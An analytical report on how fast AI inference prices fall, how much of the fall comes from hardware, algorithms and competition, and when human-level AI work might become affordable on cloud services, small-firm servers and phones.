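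Renting is much cheaper for anyone who doesn't need to keep the data in-house. DeepSeek's model cost 75 cents per physics problem at list prices, so $20,000 would pay for about 27,000 problems. The DDR5 machine would have to run nonstop for about 24 years to get through that many.

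## How fast AI inference gets cheaper and how much of that is hardware

The price of reaching a fixed score on an AI test has fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 each year. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and most of the rest comes from better models and software. But total spending has risen, because the newest models cost more to run than earlier ones did and customers keep using them for more work.

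### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost has fallen by 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that pace, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two.

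Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. That is at least 80-fold a year, far faster than average, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Across the data, the cost of matching a score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

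A group at MIT found a slower decline, of about 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI providers, for April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the lowest price for each model by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, then fitted

log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

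with the scores on a logistic scale. The coefficient c gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score. For the main estimate, they removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Prices in the sample | Fall per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
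| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

A factor below 1 would mean that the price rose, so the 13 prices for software don't even establish that it fell.

### Why the estimates differ

In both studies, the price of AI inference fell fastest for mathematics. Epoch AI found that it fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. One likely reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers and works best where a computer can check the answers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this training raised scores in mathematics and programming without directly making the models more expensive to run.

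How fast prices fall also depends on the level of difficulty. The MIT group found that the price fell 31-fold a year among models in the top range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range. Prices can also fall in jumps. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of the year. An average annual rate is therefore a poor guide to when a particular task will become affordable.

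Estimates also depend on which models they include. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, tracks the lowest price for each level of ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, and adjusts the prices for quality.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year |
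|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | cheapest model, cost per task | about 30× |
| Roodman and Bye | cheapest model, cost per question | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | best-value models, cost per benchmark | 4.7–11.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | all models, cost per benchmark | 1.6–7.0× |
| Zhu | all models, quality-adjusted price per token | 1.7–2.1× |
| Zhu | the same model over time, price per token | 1.1× |

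The range for Zhu's quality-adjusted price comes from two versions of the paper, with the higher figure from September and the lower one from the November revision. The last row shows that a customer who stays with one model saves only about 10% a year. Nearly all of the saving goes to customers who switch to newer and cheaper models, and they have to test whether the new model does their job equally well.

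Zhu also found that the price per completed task did not keep falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than the price per token fell. The other two groups also count the extra tokens but still find a large decline, probably because they look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score. A buyer who does the same can therefore expect a decline closer to their figures than to Zhu's.

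Epoch AI's earlier estimates were higher, partly because they left out the number of tokens. For example, Epoch AI found that the price of using models that scored at least 87% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from $15 to $0.18 per million tokens between November 2023 and February 2025, or about 34-fold a year.

All these figures probably overstate the saving on real work. Developers can train small models to score highly on well-known tests, and some test questions end up in the training data. When Zhu excluded benchmarks with signs of this problem, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend shifted by a factor of 1.6 a year, which is large for a trend of about twofold.

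Prices can also fall because investors cover a company's losses, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected. This is less likely for open-weight models, because many companies can compete to host them. The price of these models still fell more than fourfold a year in the MIT data, so subsidies cannot explain most of the decline.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also used open-weight models to separate the causes of falling prices, because the prices of these models should stay close to the cost of running them. Among the best-value open models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on AIME. The researchers attribute this to better hardware and better algorithms.

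To remove the contribution of hardware, they then multiplied both factors by 0.7, because Epoch AI estimates that a given computing speed becomes 30% cheaper each year. This leaves 3.2 and 3.3, so algorithms account for about a threefold drop in cost each year. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, smaller models and faster software.

To estimate the effect of competition, they divided the trend for closed models by the trend for open ones. The figure in the table comes from a similar calculation that uses the trend for all best-value models instead of the trend for closed ones.

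| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms | 3.22× | 3.28× |
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.49× |
| All three multiplied | 5.3× | 11.7× |

Without hardware improvements, the price would still have fallen 3.7-fold a year on the science test and 8.2-fold a year on the mathematics test. Hardware improvements alone would have taken almost five years, instead of one, to cut the price 5.3-fold, and about seven years to produce the 13-fold fall in Epoch AI's figures.

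The hardware factor is uncertain, but not by enough to change this conclusion. The title of the Epoch AI estimate gives the trend as a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which would make the hardware factor 1.3 and raise the algorithm factor to about 3.5. Newer estimates of chip price-performance give factors of up to 1.49.

The figure for algorithms is less certain, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 on the science test and 1.4 to 7.9 on the mathematics test. It applies only to models that offered the best value. Across all open models, the cost of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware alone should have achieved. The researchers think this is because many developers prioritize other things, such as speed or abilities that these tests don't measure.

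Competition is the least certain of the three, and its contribution cannot continue forever, because it can do little more to lower a provider's price once that price is close to cost. The MIT group saw one sudden price drop among closed models with middling science scores but no similar drop among open models, which looks more like a price war than a technical advance.

### What the split leaves out

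The split treats the three causes as independent, but some software gains need new hardware. Compressing a model to 4-bit numbers, for example, saves much more on chips with 4-bit circuits. A hardware trend that compares chips in the same number format leaves out this gain, so the calculation counts all of it under algorithms. The same applies to gains from rewriting programs to suit a new chip's memory or its links to other chips.

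Small models also depend on large amounts of computing. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. Suppose a model with 25 billion weights learned to match one with 100 billion. It would cut the cost of a million tokens from 25 cents to about 6 on the hypothetical $56,000 machine with 50 users. If the training cost $10 million, the developer would need to sell about 53 trillion tokens before the savings covered it. Cheaper hardware lowers that threshold and makes more such projects worthwhile, but the lower running cost is counted as progress in algorithms when the gains are split between hardware and algorithms.

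Finding better algorithms also takes computing, since researchers test their ideas by training models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers more than research, but a company whose computing budget grows that fast can test many more ideas each year. If chips stopped getting cheaper, algorithms would probably improve more slowly after a while. The factor of 1.4 therefore understates what hardware contributes in the long run.

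The long-run hardware trend may overstate how much hardware directly contributes to cheaper inference in 2026. The MIT data end in November 2025, before most of the increase in memory prices. A provider that buys new machines during the memory shortage gets less for its money than it would on the long-run trend, although its software can still improve.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

A customer's total bill is a product of three numbers:

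total bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose a firm pays $1,000 a month for AI inference. Over a year, the price per token falls to a fifth, but the firm switches to a model that writes five times as many tokens per task. Each task then costs the same as before. If the answers are now good enough that the firm uses the model for three times as many tasks, the monthly bill rises to $3,000.

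Such an increase in tokens is realistic. Epoch AI found in 2025 that reasoning models' average output length was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. Agents also increase token use because they read files, run programs and try again after mistakes, and the customer pays for all those tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running a benchmark on the most capable models of the day became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

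Lower prices also create new uses. Few firms would pay a person to read every paper on a topic, but many might pay for a cheap model to do it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the number of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled, and gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

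The firm in the example pays the same per task and gets three times as much done, with better answers. It may still have a problem if the extra tasks are worth less than they cost.

### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord expects the cost of inference to remain a burden. Developers have improved recent models largely through reinforcement learning, which Ord argues works mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all users, but longer answers add to the cost every time the model is used.

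Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. OpenAI published two charts of AIME scores when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. The score rose from 20 to 80% with about 100 times more computing per answer, but only from 33 to 66% with about 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20 to 80% through training alone would take two 100-fold increases in computing, or about 10,000 times as much.

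Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares what agents cost on METR's tasks with the time a person needs to do them. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on the longest tasks within its time horizon, more than a person would have cost, and it failed half of them. Ord concludes that the cost of agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

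Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new AI abilities are often expensive at first but don't stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If the first AI able to do a certain job cost $50,000 each time, the job would cost $500 after two years at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one.

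The reply also casts doubt on the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the axis for computing power, and training methods have probably improved since. In a later experiment, scores rose more than twice as fast with added computing power under one training method as under another, but the experiment used far less computing power than OpenAI did.

Epoch AI has the stronger case for any fixed task. Ord's cost analysis includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it cannot show how quickly the price of an existing ability falls. The MIT data also suggest that higher spending explains less of the progress than Ord believes. Holding the cost of running the benchmark constant roughly halves the rate at which best-value models improved on the science test, but lowers it by only about 15% in mathematics and 20% in software.

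Ord's argument holds for customers who always need the newest abilities, because each new ability starts at a high price. An ability that at first costs ten times as much as a person would match the person's cost in 11 to 17 months if prices fell 5- to 13-fold a year, or in three to four years at Zhu's rates. Until then, only wealthy customers could use it, and Ord told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that this would make access to AI unequal.

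The decline may also slow. Epoch AI notes that a model below a certain size is probably too small to be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work. Older abilities may already be approaching such limits, which would fit the slowdown from 75-fold a year for new scores to 4.7-fold after two years.

### How far a single graphics card trails the best models

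People who want to run models at home can measure progress by how long it takes before a model that runs on one consumer graphics card matches a leading model's abilities. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one consumer card with the best models overall. The top card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. At about 4.3 bits per weight, it can hold a model with up to 40 billion weights.

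| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people's votes between pairs of answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag was longest on LM Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. Developers can't train for that as directly as for a fixed exam, so its 12-month lag is probably a better guide to everyday use than a lag of six or seven months. But small models were catching up there. Their ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the leading models.

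Epoch AI assumed texts of about 8,000 tokens. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens, its key-value cache grows from 6.6 to about 15 gibibytes and leaves room for only about 25 billion weights. An owner who needs long answers must use a smaller model or compress the cache.

This comparison ends in August 2025. More recent data cover open models of any size, most of which need far more memory than a graphics card has. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. If those percentages refer to LM Arena ratings of about 1,500, the gap was about 50 points, or seven months of progress at the earlier rate. Models small enough to run on a graphics card would be further behind.

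A lag of a year matters more for agents than for answering questions. The longest time horizon METR has measured grew about sevenfold a year between March 2025 and November 2026. If models on a home computer also trail by a year on agent work, the longest tasks they can finish are about a seventh as long as those the best models can finish. Most personal computers don't have a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, although Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people.

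## When human-level inference could be widely affordable

For a few dollars, an AI model accessed over the internet can already do a research calculation that takes an expert about a day. If prices keep falling at their recent rate, the same work could cost cents by 2028. A small firm could own a machine that runs a large open model by about 2029, and a phone could run a comparable model in the early 2030s. If only hardware improved, the calculation would not cost cents, and the small firm would not have its machine, until the mid-2030s, and the phone would take until about 2050. For work that no model can do yet, the date depends mostly on when a model becomes able to do it.

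### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1998, Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000, or roughly $1,800 in 2022 prices, would match the brain's speed in the 2020s. He estimated that speed at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card came close to it in 2022 for $1,600, though that price didn't include the rest of the computer.

Moravec wrongly assumed that computers would continue to have about a megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, as they always had. At that ratio, a machine with the brain's computing power would have 100,000 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24, and the rest would cost about $2.7 million at the August 2026 price of DDR5. He also thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do, so AI research would have to wait for cheap hardware. Instead, AI companies spent billions on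 such machines and sold access to them by the token.

Kurzweil used a higher threshold and expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, was about 240 times too slow. At 40% improvement a year, the gap would close around 2038, or sooner if 4-bit operations count as calculations.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated when a company could afford to train an AI that matches people. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take, partly from the size of the brain, and how quickly that much would become affordable. The report assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy about 32% more computation each year.

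Hardware did slightly better than that. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, or about 88 billion FLOP/s in FP16. Over four years, that provides 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at peak speed. If programs reach a third of the peak, and the server, power and cooling triple the cost, a dollar buys about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times Cotra's figure. The assumed rate of improvement was also accurate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

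Cotra's large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra expected algorithms to make training 30% more efficient each year, while later data showed a rate of about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how little compute newer programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Matching AlexNet was easy by then, and efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks.

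Spending, chips and algorithms together were expected to multiply effective computing by 3.6 each year, but they multiplied it by 10.7. Closing a trillionfold gap would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the measured one. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later model of the same kind, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) fits a model to 1,948 GPUs and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of their progress. It projects that if transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, GPU performance will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32.

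It is too early to say whether the dates are right, but the ceiling has mattered little for AI. The model leaves out matrix units, lower-precision number formats and 3D stacking, and a B200 already reaches 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16. The model also uses process node names to represent transistor size, although those names no longer correspond to any physical dimension.

### How long a price fall takes

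If the price falls by the same factor every year, the waiting time is

years = ln(total fall) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

| What improves | Yearly factor | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 1.08 | 30 years | 60 years |
| Chips, without one-off gains such as tensor cores | 1.24 | 11 years | 21 years |
| Chips, slower estimate | 1.3 | 9 years | 18 years |
| Chips, faster estimate | 1.4 | 7 years | 14 years |
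| Chips since 2023 | 1.49 | 6 years | 12 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and competition, slower estimate | 4.7 | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and competition, faster estimate | 13 | 11 months | 22 months |

The last two rows give the measured declines in the price of reaching a fixed test score. Only customers who keep switching models get the full declines.

### Access over the internet

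GPT-6 Astra solved research problems in theoretical physics for an average of $2.33 each. Any firm that employs physicists can afford that, but it is expensive for someone who earns a few dollars a day. If wide access requires a price of 23 cents, the price would reach that level between late 2027 and mid-2028 if it kept falling at the recent total rate. With better hardware alone, it would take until 2033 to 2035.

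Agents that work all day cost far more. OpenAI's researchers used agents that would cost roughly $53 an hour at list prices, or $424 for eight hours. A hundredfold price drop would bring a day's work down to about $4. That would happen between late 2028 and the end of 2029 at the total rate of price decline, or between 2040 and 2044 from hardware improvements alone.

Both calculations assume that providers pass on their savings, which they may not do during a shortage. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

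### A machine for a small firm

Four GPUs that can hold a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 cost about $500,000 over five years, including the rest of the server, power and cooling. If a small firm can spend a tenth of that, or $10,000 a year, hardware improvements alone would again take until 2033 to 2035 to bring the cost within its budget.

Better algorithms help only if they make models smaller, because most of the money goes to memory. The MIT group's estimate of a roughly threefold gain a year also includes gains that don't shrink the model, such as faster software. If each year models of equal ability shrink by a factor of 1.8 and hardware improves by 40%, the firm can afford its machine in mid-2029. The factor of 1.8 is a guess, about the square root of the total gain. The table changes one assumption at a time.

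| Assumption | Years until the machine costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|
| Hardware improves by 40% a year and models shrink 1.8-fold | 2.5 |
| Hardware improves by 30% a year | 2.7 |
| The firm can spend only half as much | 3.2 |
| Hardware gets no cheaper until mid-2028 | 3.1 |
| Hardware never gets cheaper | 3.9 |
| Models shrink 3.2-fold a year | 1.5 |
| Models do not shrink | 6.8 |

The date depends most on how fast algorithms improve. If chips never became cheaper again, the firm would wait an extra year and a half, but if models stopped shrinking, it would wait more than four years longer. The memory shortage adds about seven months to the wait.

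A firm that can accept 17 tokens a second can already use the cheaper machine with $20,000 worth of DDR5, and high-bandwidth flash may provide another cheaper option from 2028. Both options depend on open models.

### A personal device

*Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. If the lag stays that short, a home computer with such a card will match today's best models on standard tests by late 2027, though the card costs around $2,500.

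A phone is a much harder case. At 4.5 bits per weight, R1 takes up 377 gigabytes, which would cost about $10,000 at the August 2026 price of DDR5. Suppose phone makers could spend $100 per phone on memory for the model. If the price of memory stays flat until the end of 2028 and then falls 19% a year, as DDR4's used to, 377 gigabytes will cost $100 in about 2050.

Smaller models would bring the date forward by almost two decades. To run on a phone that can spare 8 gigabytes, a model would need to be 47 times smaller than R1. If models shrink 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year and memory gets cheaper from 2029, this could become possible between 2030 and 2033. However, a model of that size would have about 14 billion weights, which may be too few for a good general agent. In that case, the date would still depend on memory prices.

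Energy is a smaller obstacle. At 20 tokens a second, R1 would need about 17 watts to read the weights it uses for each token from ordinary phone memory, several times what a phone can handle. DRAM bonded directly to the processor could cut that to 2 to 3 watts, and a smaller model would need less.

### How many workers the world's chips could run

Even at a low price, there may not be enough computing for everyone. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest AI sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies about 44 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold 20 million by the end of 2025. The stock was tripling each year and at that rate would have reached about 35 million by July, so 44 million is plausible but perhaps a little high.

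How many agents those chips could run at once depends enormously on what one agent needs.

| Assumption about one agent | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central guess for the brain | 44 million |
| 40 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights, 10,000 tokens of text | 1.4 billion |
| The same, with 100,000 tokens of text | 130 million |
| $53 of computing an hour, as for OpenAI's researchers | 1 million |

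The two middle rows count a B200 as 2.5 H100s and use the maximum speeds its memory allows, which real systems do not reach. The last row values the world's chips at $1.16 an hour per H100-equivalent, based on the price of a B300 server. An agent can work 168 hours a week and a person works about 40, so each agent might cover the hours of four people.

For difficult work, the last row is the most realistic because it reflects what the best agents use now. Its estimate is still too low, since list prices include profit. If computing accounts for a third of the price, the world's chips could run 3 million such agents, which would work as many hours as about 12 million people. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. At simpler jobs, the same chips could do the work of hundreds of millions of people.

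Only part of this capacity is available for such work. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and they need much of their share for research and training. Companies use other chips for tasks such as choosing which advertisements and social media posts to show.

Capacity for long agentic tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that continued, capacity for 3 million agents would grow to about 300 million in three years, even without better algorithms. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Providers may then ration access or keep prices high, even as the cost of each task falls.

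### What limits chips and power

Memory and packaging limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, about a doubling each year. Memory makers cannot expand production that fast, because large new factories may not open until 2028.

Power could become the tighter limit. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 44 million H100-equivalents would need about 49 gigawatts. If the world's AI computing kept tripling every year and chips became 40% more efficient annually, power use would grow 2.1-fold a year. It would reach about 480 gigawatts by mid-2029, roughly the average electricity use of the United States.

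Building a gigawatt data center takes about two years, according to Epoch AI. The largest existing one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

OpenAI has expanded faster than the industry by taking a growing share of the world's chips. In an illustration from May 2026, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their use each year, while the total triples. At those rates, they would use about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total.

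To quadruple the total each year, companies would have to increase their spending 2.7-fold annually if chips improve by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $20 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of everything the world produces. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

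Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. On that assumption, a company that would otherwise own a trillion dollars' worth of computing by about 2030 would do so around 2035.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that growth can last until 2030. AI companies' revenues had been tripling each year, and an AI that automated a large part of office work would be worth trillions of dollars, enough to justify the investment. The report lists a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown. It forecast that installed computing would grow 2.3-fold a year, and actual growth in 2025 was about threefold.

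Most of the limits would take effect only around 2030 or later, so the arguments conflict less than they seem to. A slowdown would also be gradual. If spending on chips stopped growing but each dollar bought 40% more computing power every year, the world's total computing power would still grow about tenfold in five years. This assumes that the total had been growing 2.5-fold a year before the slowdown and that few chips were retired.

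### Whether stalled hardware would delay broad use

Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* argues that AI progress would slow if transistors stopped shrinking. In this view, leading developers are short of time rather than money, so the computing they can put into a model depends on the speed of each chip. That speed has doubled about every two years, mainly through smaller transistors and more cores. Since the article appeared, developers have kept increasing their computing mostly by buying more chips, which is a reason to doubt that the speed of each chip limits them.

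A stall in hardware would also slow research on algorithms, which needs computing power. Chip makers fund each new manufacturing process with income from the current one. If spending on AI chips levelled off around 2030, the money for shrinking transistors further might level off too, and progress in hardware and algorithms could slow at the same time.

Others doubt that a stall is near. *The pace of progress 4 years later* argues that transistors kept shrinking faster than its author had expected and that claimed physical limits often understate how much room remains. It adds that computing could still get cheaper in other ways if shrinking stopped. TSMC's published plans support only part of this, since they show density still rising but by at most about 20% per node.

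The strongest argument that hardware is secondary is that Cotra's forecast was nearly right about the price of computing but still about 20 years too late, because it underestimated how much algorithms would improve. The calculation for the small firm also suggests that hardware is secondary. Hardware matters most for a phone, which has room for little memory and cannot share it with other users.

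### Forecasts from 2026

Recent forecasts measure different things, and none gives a date for affordability.

| Forecast | What it measures | Date or amount |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | the range of current estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | late 2020s to 2040s |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | computing used by OpenAI and Anthropic, if recent growth continues | about 80% of the world's total within five years |
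| Outside analysts, cited by Epoch AI in May 2026 | data centre power of OpenAI and Anthropic | 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI, internal forecast | its own data centre power | at least 10 gigawatts in 2027 |

AGI usually means AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person, which is much harder than solving one physics problem. A forecast of when AGI will exist does not predict its price. The best models still fall short of AGI. In November, Epoch AI tested six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

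METR's time horizons give a rough date for longer work. They reached 27 hours in November 2026 after growing about sevenfold a year. At that pace, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in late 2027. In everyday research, horizons seem to be about a tenth as long, which moves the date to around the end of 2028. If the first model able to do such work costs ten times as much as a person, and its price then falls 5- to 13-fold a year, it will cost the same as a person between late 2028 and mid-2030. These dates assume that the growth in horizons continues and that succeeding half of the time is enough. Employers who need more reliable work would have to wait longer.
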